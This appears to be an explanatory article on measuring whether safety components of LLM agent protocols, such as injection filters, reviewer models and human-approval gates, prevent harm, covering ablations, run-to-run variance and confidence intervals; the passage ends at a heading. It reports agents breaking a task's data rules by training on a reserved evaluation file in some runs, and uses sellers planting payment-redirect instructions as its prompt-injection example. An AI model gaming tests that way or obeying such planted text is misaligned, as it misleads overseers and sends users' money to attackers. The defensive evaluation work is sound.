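# Testing whether a safety component of an LLM agent protocol matters: ablations, threshold sweeps, confidence intervals and the limits of simulation

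## What a test of a safety component has to answer

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects such a model to tools. The model proposes a step, such as opening a web page, sending a message or paying an invoice. The program carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. The agent protocol is the set of fixed rules, checks and message formats that developers put around this loop to govern what the agent may do and how it deals with tools, users and other agents. A component is any separable part of the protocol, such as a filter on incoming text, a second model that reviews proposed actions, or a rule that certain actions need a person's approval.

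Developers add many of these components for safety, but each one takes time or money to run, and most will sometimes stop legitimate work by mistake. Developers therefore need experiments to find out whether a given component prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. Many of the methods come from older fields such as clinical trials and have only recently been applied to agents. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment a draft guide to benchmark testing of language models and agents. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

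The word "protocol" has a second use in this literature. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation protocol" for all the procedures a tester follows to choose test items, query the model and score the output. An agent protocol, by contrast, is part of what is being tested.

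### A purchasing agent with three checks

Suppose a company lets an agent buy its office supplies. An employee asks the agent to buy printer toner for at most 400 dollars. The agent writes to several sellers, compares their offers and prepares a payment. The seller is the agent's counterparty, the other side of the interaction. In other settings, the counterparty is a user, a buyer or another agent. Most sellers are honest, but a few hide instructions in their messages for the agent to send the money to a different bank account. Planting text in material that an agent will read, so that it acts against its user, is called indirect prompt injection.

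The company uses three safety components. A message filter screens everything sellers write and drops messages that look like planted instructions. A reviewer model, which is a second LLM, scores how well each proposed payment matches the employee's request, from 0 to 100. A rule holds every payment that scores below 60 until a person in the accounts department has looked at it.

The reviewer and the rule together form a gate, a component that lets an action pass, blocks it or hands it to someone else. The message filter is a simpler gate that only passes or blocks. The score of 60 is the threshold, the point at which the gate changes its decision. Raising the threshold to 80 sends more payments, both fraudulent and honest, to the accounts department, and lowering it to 30 lets more of both go straight through. Changing the threshold therefore changes two error rates, the share of frauds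 that the gate passes and the share of honest payments that it holds up. Together, these rates are the gate's operating point.

Working systems closely resemble this invented example. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google browser agent that can shop for its user. A classifier checks every page for prompt injection, a separate model vets each proposed action against the user's goal, and the agent is meant to pause for the user before it completes a purchase. The vetting model receives only a summary of the action, not the page's text, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. Other gates use simpler quantities than a model's score, such as a sum of money. In a scenario from *Think Before You Act* (2026), a procurement agent tries to place a 45,000 dollar order where the limit is 10,000, and the system suspends the order and sends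 it to the supply chain manager. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding agent in which a classifier passes or blocks each tool call. A person takes over the approvals if the agent can make no progress after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. This gate therefore has a second threshold, on the number of blocks, which a tester who studied only the classifier would miss.

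### The quantity to estimate

The question "Does the reviewer work?" becomes testable when it is restated as the outcome with the reviewer minus the outcome without it, over a named set of tasks and for a named version of the model. Statisticians call such a quantity an "estimand", which *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) defines as the quantity that a score is intended to estimate. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate the tools and skills they add to agents, connects the difference between "on" and "off" to the practical decision of whether to switch the module on in its current form.

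In a hypothetical test, a tester writes 200 purchasing tasks, and in 100 of them a seller attempts fraud. With the reviewer in place, 5 fraudulent payments go out. That figure alone doesn't show whether the reviewer helped, because the agent might have ignored nearly all of the planted instructions anyway. The tester then runs the same tasks without the reviewer and counts 20 fraudulent payments. The estimate is therefore that the reviewer prevented 15 frauds per 100 attacked tasks in this experiment.

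The estimate applies only to the tasks and model tested. Crude frauds would give a different figure from subtle ones, and a newer purchasing model might refuse most frauds unaided, leaving the reviewer little to catch. Huang points out that a test of an agent always tests a whole configuration, including the base model, the prompts and tools around it, the stopping rule and the budget. A test of one component also depends on the rest of the configuration. If the company removed the message filter, more planted instructions would reach the purchasing model and the reviewer would see a different stream of payments. The reviewer's measured effect could then rise or fall even though the reviewer itself had not changed.

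Zhang borrows a clinical-trial checklist that helps define the quantity a test estimates. The checklist, from the international guideline ICH E9(R1), requires trial designers to specify the population, the treatment, the outcome variable, how to handle events that interrupt the treatment, and the summary figure. For the purchasing agent, the population is the 200 tasks, the treatment is the reviewer with its threshold at 60, the outcome is a payment to the wrong account, and the summary is a difference between two rates. Deciding how to handle interruptions takes more thought. The reviewer may time out, the agent may run out of permitted steps before proposing a payment, or the person in accounts may never reply. A tester who discards every run in which the company's reviewer timed out has estimated the effect of a different reviewer, one that never times out.

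The tester also has to define "without the reviewer". A tester can delete the reviewer or keep it in place and overwrite its scores with a constant, and the two versions may behave differently. A reviewer model also uses computation, and Zhang counts that overhead as part of the effect of deploying a module. To find out whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, such as on a better purchasing model, a company needs a separate comparison in which both versions have the same budget.

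### Harm prevented and legitimate work lost

If the company moved the threshold above 100, every payment would wait for a person, and if that person approved nothing, fraud would fall to zero. A tester who counted only frauds would have to rate this the best possible gate, even though the company could no longer buy toner. *ActGov* (2026), which proposes a check on agents' actions, makes the general point that a defense that blocks everything reduces attackers' success to nearly zero and usefulness to zero. Zhu (2026) similarly observes in *SwarmSafe-Delta* that an agent that never acts can avoid breaking any policy without having done its task.

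A test of a safety component therefore needs at least two outcomes. Security researchers commonly use the attack success rate, the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker's goal is carried out, and benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. *Kairos* (2026), another proposed defense, compares both measures with and without the defense. It also measures utility under attack, the share of users' tasks that the agent still completes during an attack. This third measure is useful because two agents can prevent the same fraud but differ in how much useful work they still do. One purchasing agent might drop a suspicious message and buy from an honest seller, while another abandons the whole order, which lets any malicious seller stop the company from buying anything.

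When a gate hands a payment to a person for review, the payment is neither a prevented fraud nor a lost purchase until that person decides. Counting every held fraud as prevented assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. It is safer to record how many payments the gate holds and what the reviewer does with them. The reviewer's time also counts against the gate. Anthropic says its auto mode aims to balance users' wish not to be interrupted with the avoidance of harmful actions, and Parker describes tuning Chrome's gates to remove unnecessary friction while improving security.

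The two outcomes are informative only if the tasks are well chosen. If the fraudulent tasks all involve large sums and the legitimate ones small sums, a gate can score well just by stopping large payments. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) avoids this by building tasks in pairs. In one pair, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's records lowers it to 50,000. In one version the notice is already in force, so the agent should refuse. In the other it takes effect later, so the agent should approve. The payment is the same in both versions, so its size can't distinguish them. Zhao and Lin count prohibited actions in the first version and completed work in the second. They also count the pairs in which the agent got both versions right, and an agent that refuses everything scores zero on this measure even though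 it takes no prohibited actions.

Suppose the reviewer that prevents 15 frauds per 100 attacked tasks also cuts completed purchases from 90 to 82 per 100 legitimate tasks. Whether it is worth using depends on what a fraud costs, what a lost purchase costs and how often sellers attack. In the test, half of the tasks contained an attack. If only one purchase in a thousand does in practice, and the same rates hold, the reviewer prevents 15 frauds and loses about 8,000 legitimate orders per 100,000 purchases. The company might still want the reviewer if a single fraud could ruin it, but it cannot decide that from the test alone.

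### Three questions and the designs that fit them

People who ask whether a component matters are usually asking three questions. Did the component change the outcome in this experiment? How certain are we of the size of the change? Would the change hold with other tasks, models and counterparties? Each question needs different evidence, so a good answer to one may leave another unanswered.

An ablation tests whether a component caused a change in the outcome. It changes or removes that component and measures what changes in the whole system. Everything else has to stay the same, which is difficult to ensure. Zhu and Chang (2026) warn in *When Guardrails Look Effective* that an effect credited to a guardrail may really come from a friendlier output format introduced with it. If the purchasing agent with the reviewer also fills in a tidier payment form than the agent without it, the difference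 between their results measures the combined effect of the reviewer and the form. Zhu's strict design for teams of agents generates the earlier agents' work once and freezes it, then varies only the message that the last agent receives. The task, model, tools and permissions stay the same.

An ablation compares two settings, so a disappointing result may reflect a badly placed threshold more than a useless reviewer. To check for this, the tester can run a threshold sweep, which is a set of runs that differ only in the threshold, and report the outcomes as a curve. For the purchasing agent, a sweep from 0 to 100 would plot the frauds prevented against the purchases lost at each threshold.

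The size of the effect is uncertain because the same agent can handle the same task differently on two occasions. A run is one complete execution of the agent on a task or a set of tasks. A seed is a number that fixes one source of randomness. Fixing the seed that shuffles the sellers' offers, for example, does not fix the model's random choice of words, which testers often cannot fix at all. Zhu had no access to the sampling seeds of the commercially hosted models and instead ran every combination of task and model five times. Repeated runs over many tasks allow a tester to compute a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Zhu also notes that repeating a task does not add a new one. Five runs of each of the 200 purchasing tasks make 1,000 runs but cover only 200 situations.

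The same limit applies to external validity, which is whether the result would hold elsewhere. A tester could run the 200 tasks a thousand times each and learn the reviewer's effect on them almost exactly. The interval would be very narrow, but it would reflect only the variation included in the experiment. It would not account for sellers who write in another language, a fraud that nobody had thought of when the tester wrote the tasks, or next year's purchasing model. To learn about those, the tester has to vary the tasks, the models and the counterparties, and at some point look at real use. Zhang also cautions that the failure rate in a stress test, which searches for failures on purpose, depends on how its designers chose the scenarios and is not the rate at which harm occurs in ordinary operation.

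A precise result can also mislead if the experiment lacks construct validity, which means that it contains and measures the thing its claim names. More data does not fix this. Testers rarely let an unproven agent spend money with real firms, so the sellers in such a test are usually simulated counterparties, played by a language model or a script. Zhu and Chang note that calling a model a "self-interested seller" does not establish that it pursues profit. If it does not, the experiment does not test self-interested sellers. The tester can also measure the wrong outcome, for instance by counting suspicious messages when the claim is about money lost to fraud. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a sound causal effect on a badly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question", though it was written for trials that give some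 people access to AI and withhold it from others.

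## How much identical runs differ

The simplest experiment on an agent protocol is to run the same configuration twice. In the hypothetical purchasing test, 5 fraudulent payments went out with the reviewer and 20 without it. A second run with the reviewer on the same 200 tasks might result in 5 fraudulent payments again, or 2, or 11. The tester can't tell whether the reviewer explains the difference of 15 without knowing how much the count varies between identical runs.

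In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), one configuration of a coding agent outscored another by 0.054 on a small family of tasks, largely because of a 0.300 gap on one task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times. The lead shrank to 0.0035, and the two configurations scored the same every time on the task behind most of the original lead.

### What can vary between two runs

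A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the program around the model draws one. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a greater chance, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. This sampling is the best-known source of variation between identical runs, but an agent test has at least five others.

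| Source | Example from the purchasing test | What a tester can do to hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The agent words its first message to a seller differently | Set temperature 0 or a sampling seed, if the provider offers them |
| Hardware and batching | The server handles the agent's request together with more or fewer requests from other customers | Run the model on the tester's own machines with software built for repeatable output |
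| Environment | A web page loads late, or an order from an earlier run is still in the system | Restore a saved starting state before every run |
| Simulated counterparty | The model that plays the seller asks a different price | Replace the model with a script |
| Task draw | The tester happened to write these 200 tasks and not 200 others | Use the same tasks for every configuration |
| Training of a learned gate | A message filter trained again on the same data blocks different messages | Keep one trained filter throughout |

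An agent's results can vary between runs even when every run starts from the same environment. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 23 business applications, such as accounting and project-management tools. It reset every application to the same starting state before each task and fixed the software versions and data. Across four models, scores were still roughly 8 points higher for the best of three attempts than for a single attempt.

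Rerunning a finished agent does not retrain its gate, so differences that come from training are easy to overlook. Jarmak recounts an experiment in which Dodge and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BERT 2,100 times with identical settings and different seeds, and got substantially different results. BERT and the data sets were small by today's standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a modern filter. Even so, training one message filter and running it fifty times tests only that filter, and a claim about the training method requires training several.

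Fixing every source of variation is sometimes a mistake, because the test then gives a precise result for only one arbitrary combination of circumstances, and the deployed agent will meet many. Jarmak advises testers to randomize incidental factors and, where the design allows, to give both configurations the same random draws. Both versions of the purchasing agent would then see the sellers' offers in the same shuffled order, with a new shuffle for each pair of runs.

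### What a seed does and does not fix

A seed fixes only one source of randomness, and some seeds fix none. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) notes that the seed number in its main experiments is a label that no part of the code reads. When a paper reports "five seeds", the reader therefore has to check what the seed controlled.

Hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, can give different outputs even when the sampling seed is fixed. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises a "best effort" at determinism but no guarantee. With each answer, OpenAI also returns a fingerprint, a code for the server configuration that may change a few times a year. Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that answers can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. In *Is the seed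 parameter getting deprecated?*, a user of its developer forum reports that one of the company's interfaces has no seed setting and that another marks it as deprecated.

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, when the program no longer draws tokens at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect that order. In a passage that the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, the lab names the server's unpredictable load, which changes the batch size, as the primary cause. A tiny rounding difference can swap the order of the two most probable tokens when they are nearly tied.

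Some providers no longer let users set the temperature. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *ACED* that the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models they reached through Amazon Bedrock reject any explicit temperature. Anyone testing those models through Bedrock has to accept the provider's default and measure how much runs vary under it.

### Sixty thousand attempts at the same 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of this variation. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from software projects. An agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has solved the problem. The researchers ran three open-weight models, each at its recommended temperature and at 0, on two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its steps). They ran each of these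 twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt.

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best, so a single run could have produced either figure. The table gives Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for the average share of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points.

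| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

No row of the table shows a smaller spread at temperature 0. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the table doesn't prove that temperature 0 makes agents less repeatable, but there is no sign that it makes them more so. Temperature 0 can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other, so a tester who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have measured a much weaker agent than the one people use.

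Small differences grow because each token a model generates depends on the tokens before it. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that the runs in a pair usually diverged within the first 1% of the record. Runs of DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold diverged even at temperature 0, where the median point of divergence was the 56th token, compared with the 5th at the recommended temperature.

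In one of their examples, the task was to add a method to the Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. From the 94th token, one run planned to search for the class and the other planned to check the source code. The first agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

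### Retries and consistency

An average over runs hides whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Two measures bring this out. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose a tester has made m attempts at each task, and c of them succeeded on a given task. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The estimates are then:

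pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

A task's contribution to pass@k is 1 minus the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. Its contribution to pass^k is the share that contain only successes. A task with 7 successes in 10 attempts contributes 1 − 1/120, or 0.99, to pass@3 and 35/120, or 0.29, to pass^3. At k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

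DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% every time (pass^5), so the tasks it solved every time accounted for fewer than half of its successes. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent, solving 63.5% of tasks on one attempt, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% all five times.

In a security test, the success being measured may be the attacker's. Suppose that over ten runs of the purchasing test, an average of 5 frauds per 100 attacked tasks get past the reviewer. The same 5 frauds might succeed in every run, or 50 of the 100 might each succeed in one run out of ten. The attack success rate is 5% either way, but by the formula for pass@5, a seller who can try five times succeeds on 5% of the tasks in the first case and 25% in the second. These figures assume the seller repeats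 the same message and learns nothing from the failures, so a seller who adapts could do better.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between runs and δ the smallest difference that the tester wants to detect. If each of two versions gets n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a tester counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that line, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs for each version:

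n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues set σ to 1.5 points, the median in their experiment. Detecting a difference of 2 points then requires 8.8 runs of each version (9 in practice), and detecting a difference of 1 point requires 35.3 (36 in practice), because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. On 500 tasks, even 9 runs of each of two versions come to 9,000 attempts.

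These figures hold the tasks fixed. More repeats cannot reduce the error that comes from having drawn these 500 problems and not others.

A tester with a smaller set of tasks cannot use the value of 1.5 either. If chance acts separately on each task, the standard deviation of the overall score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. On 100 similar tasks it would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take 45 runs of each version instead of 9. The spread also depends on the mix of tasks. Tasks the agent always or never solves add nothing to it, and tasks it solves half the time add the most.

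A score on SWE-bench Verified is now a poor guide to what an agent can do. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, "SWE-bench Verified", September 2026). The comparison of identical runs is still valid, since both runs face the same flawed tests. But the three models are well behind the current leaders, and a newer agent may vary more or less from run to run.

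### Why the number has to come from a pilot

Two recent studies reached opposite results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested agents on one task, improving a program that predicts late flights. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agents never saw, using the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715. They combined three agent programs with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

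The highest and lowest averages among the six pairings differed by 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation among runs of one pairing was 0.0107, so identical runs differed more than the pairings did. Scoring error explains little of the variation among identical runs, because it was about twenty times smaller. When the researchers drew three rule-abiding runs from each of two pairings on the same model and compared the averages, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Using nearly the same formula as above, they estimated that they would need 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell the agents apart.

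The study also shows that a test with few runs can easily miss rare violations. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from these runs. In the worst pairing, 5 of 52 runs broke a rule. A tester who ran that pairing three times would have had about a three-in-four chance of seeing no violation.

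Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found far steadier behavior in *CUA-Speedrun*, where they ran GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting five times on each of 50 tasks in ordinary desktop software. On 48 of the tasks, its score was identical in all five runs. Retrying helped very little, since the model fully solved 87.2% of tasks on an average attempt and 88.0% in at least one of five.

Even so, the overall score was 91.62 in four runs and 87.62 in the other, because each task is worth 2 points out of 100 and both unstable tasks went wrong in the same run. The agent behaved almost identically each time, yet the standard deviation of 1.8 points is as large as the largest in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, so standard deviations are hard to interpret without knowing the number of tasks.

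The consistency of the scores also depended on the test setup. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the test with a faster connection between the agent and the desktop, which sometimes returned a screenshot before the software had reacted to a click. The number of tasks with identical scores fell from 48 to 45. Runs with the same score could also differ in the steps the agent took. On one spreadsheet task, all five runs succeeded, but the agent needed seven batches of actions in one run and two in another. If a safety claim concerns what an agent does during a task, such as whether it opens a confidential file, the tester has to compare the steps as well as the results.

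Any fixed number of runs, such as three or ten, would therefore be more than some agents need and too few for others. The tester has to run a pilot with the actual agent and tasks, estimate σ, and choose δ beforehand as the smallest difference that would change the decision. The estimate of σ is itself uncertain. If ten pilot runs give a σ of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the true value is about 1.0 to 2.7, and detecting a difference of 2 points could take anywhere from 5 to 30 runs. With twenty pilot runs, that range narrows to between 6 and 19. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least twenty from reinforcement learning research, and it seems sensible to plan for the upper part of the range.

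### An ablation that changes nothing

Repeated runs can also serve as a control. Chen and colleagues gave agents 54 simulated production systems, each with a hidden fault, and allowed 15 experiments to find a repair. In the standard setting, an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes. One ablation gave it the full history instead. For three models, the researchers also ran the standard setting two more times and reported these reruns in the same table as the ablations, with the same statistics. The figures below show the percentage of systems each model repaired.

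| Model | Standard setting, three runs | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39, 35, 39 | 52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50, 35, 46 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50, 59, 50 | 65 |

GPT-6.1 Sol fell by 15 points between its first and second runs (95% confidence interval 4 to 28, p = 0.039). The p-value means that if only chance were at work, a gap at least this large would appear about 4 times in 100. If the second run had been labeled "reviewer removed", most readers would have accepted the drop as evidence that the reviewer matters.

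One p-value below 0.05 among the six reruns in the table is not very surprising, since the chance of at least one is up to about 26% if the reruns are independent. Chen and colleagues also used a stricter outcome, counting the systems for which the agent both found a repair and correctly explained the fault. In the same rerun, this share fell from 43% to 22% (p = 0.003), which is harder to dismiss. The drop may still be luck, but something may have changed on the provider's servers between the two runs and affected many tasks at once. A test that treats the 54 systems as independent evidence can't distinguish such a shift from the effect of an ablation.

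The reruns also change how the real ablation looks. Chen and colleagues compared every ablation with the model's first run, so an unusually good or bad first run could hide an effect or create a false one. The choice of run hardly matters for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored at least 13 points higher with the full history than in any of its three standard runs. GPT-6 Astra's gain is 15 points over its first run but only 6 over its second. With the full history, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52%, which is only 2 points above its first and best run but about 8 points above the average of all three.

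Every ablation should therefore have an unchanged rerun beside it, and preferably several, because a single rerun may be close to the first by chance. The tester should put the reruns through the same scripts and statistical comparison as the ablation. It also helps to alternate the versions over time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger model with runs of a smaller one from the day before, so they could argue only that a change at the provider was unlikely to explain the gain. In the purchasing test, the tester would run the agent with the reviewer, without it, with it again, and so on. If the fraud counts were 5, 9 and 4 with the reviewer and 20, 17 and 23 without, the reviewer's effect would be much larger than the variation between identical runs. If the counts overlapped, as with 5, 16 and 9 against 20, 12 and 23, the tester would need more runs.

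A rerun that matches the first run in every detail is also worth checking, because the test software may have returned the model's stored answers instead of running the model again.

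## Confidence intervals for one result and for a difference

Repeated runs show how well an agent does on the tasks in a test, but the company with the purchasing agent will deal with other sellers and place other orders. Before calculating a confidence interval, the tester therefore has to decide whether the population is only the tasks in the test or all the tasks that could equally well have been in it.

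*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. The estimates are often nearly the same, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for chance in which questions were drawn. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

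The fixed set is sometimes the right choice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where a learner only has to know those questions. A company might also have a list of 40 payments that its agent must never make. But most claims about a safety component concern frauds that are not in the test, so for those claims the wider population is the right choice.

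### Variance between tasks and within tasks

Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random and runs the agent K times on each. The score of a single run has two parts. One is the agent's long-run average on that task, which differs from task to task because some are harder. The other is the luck of that run. Averaging K runs leaves the first part unchanged and divides the variance of the second by K. Averaging over n independent tasks then divides the total by n. The standard error (SE) is the standard deviation that the overall score would have if the tester repeated the whole experiment with newly drawn tasks:

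SE² = (variance between tasks)/n + (mean variance within tasks)/(nK)

Miller (2024) applied this split to language model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the fixed set is the whole population, only the second term remains.

Suppose the variance between tasks is 0.10 and the mean variance within tasks is 0.12, which would fit an agent that completes about two-thirds of its tasks. The within-task variance is close to the 0.11 implied by the typical spread of 1.5 percentage points that Bjarnason and colleagues report on 500 tasks. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

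| Tasks | Runs of each task | SE for these tasks only | SE for all tasks like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

One run of 500 tasks gives a much more precise estimate for the wider population of tasks than five runs of 100 tasks, although both take 500 attempts. With 100 tasks, no number of runs brings the standard error below 3.2 points. Treating five runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent results would give a standard error of 2.1 points instead of the correct 3.5. To avoid this mistake, the tester can average each task's results across the five runs, then divide the standard deviation of the 100 averages by the square root of 100.

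Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the limit. Miller imagines a model that answers true-or-false questions, with its chance of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each of those chances becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs can't reduce the variance between questions.

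Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the model has one number for each agent's ability and one for each task's difficulty, and the difference between them determines the odds of success. The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a common bell curve and estimates its width from the data. With results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions.

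A mixed model also separates the two variances, which helps a tester decide whether to add problems or repeat runs. In NIST's example, the language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. They answered each table problem more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next. Adding problems would therefore help more with the table test, while repeating runs would be relatively more useful for the logic questions.

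### Tasks that share a source

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but testers often write several versions of the same task. The 100 frauds in the purchasing test might be ten versions each of ten ideas, with different sums and sellers' names. An agent that falls for one version will probably fall for the others, so the results form clusters.

Miller adapts a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. Write sᵢ for the score on task i and s̄ for the average score:

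clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different tasks in the same cluster

When tasks in a cluster tend to score above or below the average together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

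A tester can also predict how much clustering will increase the variance. If each cluster has m tasks, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variance that lies between clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this rule on a small mathematics model and a set of school problems built from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider with 10 templates than with 100, and with 10 they contained the true score in only 51% of the draws.

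In Qiu's pilot data ρ was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems from 10 templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Clustering was weaker among software tasks from the same project. There ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Corrections that use only the test's own results need many clusters. When Qiu resampled whole clusters (a method explained below), the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and never with a single software project, because differences between projects can't be estimated from one project. Taking ρ from a pilot or from earlier results on other systems restored coverage to 93–98%. For the purchasing test, devising more frauds would be better still.

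### Rates near zero and the Wilson interval

The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For a success rate p̂ over n tasks with one run each, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If 5 of 100 frauds succeed, the interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. If 1 of 20 succeeds, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative rates.

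Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which many testers use instead, also contained it less than 95% of the time on small sets.

The Wilson interval works better and is as easy to compute. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p and not from the observed rate. Solving for the two ends gives, with z = 1.96:

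[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 5 frauds in 100, the Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2%, and for 1 in 20 it is 0.9% to 23.6%. Both have higher endpoints than the textbook intervals, so the textbook method makes a good gate look safer than the evidence supports.

Miller regards the central limit theorem as sufficient for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for thousands, so they disagree mainly about tests with a few hundred. For those tests, the textbook interval is often only slightly too narrow. But attack success rates tend to be close to zero, where the approximation is worst, and using Wilson's formula instead takes no extra work. Wilson's formula still assumes one result from each independent task. For small clustered sets, the only method that reached the right coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations was a Bayesian model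 that included the clusters.

### No successful attacks in 64 attempts

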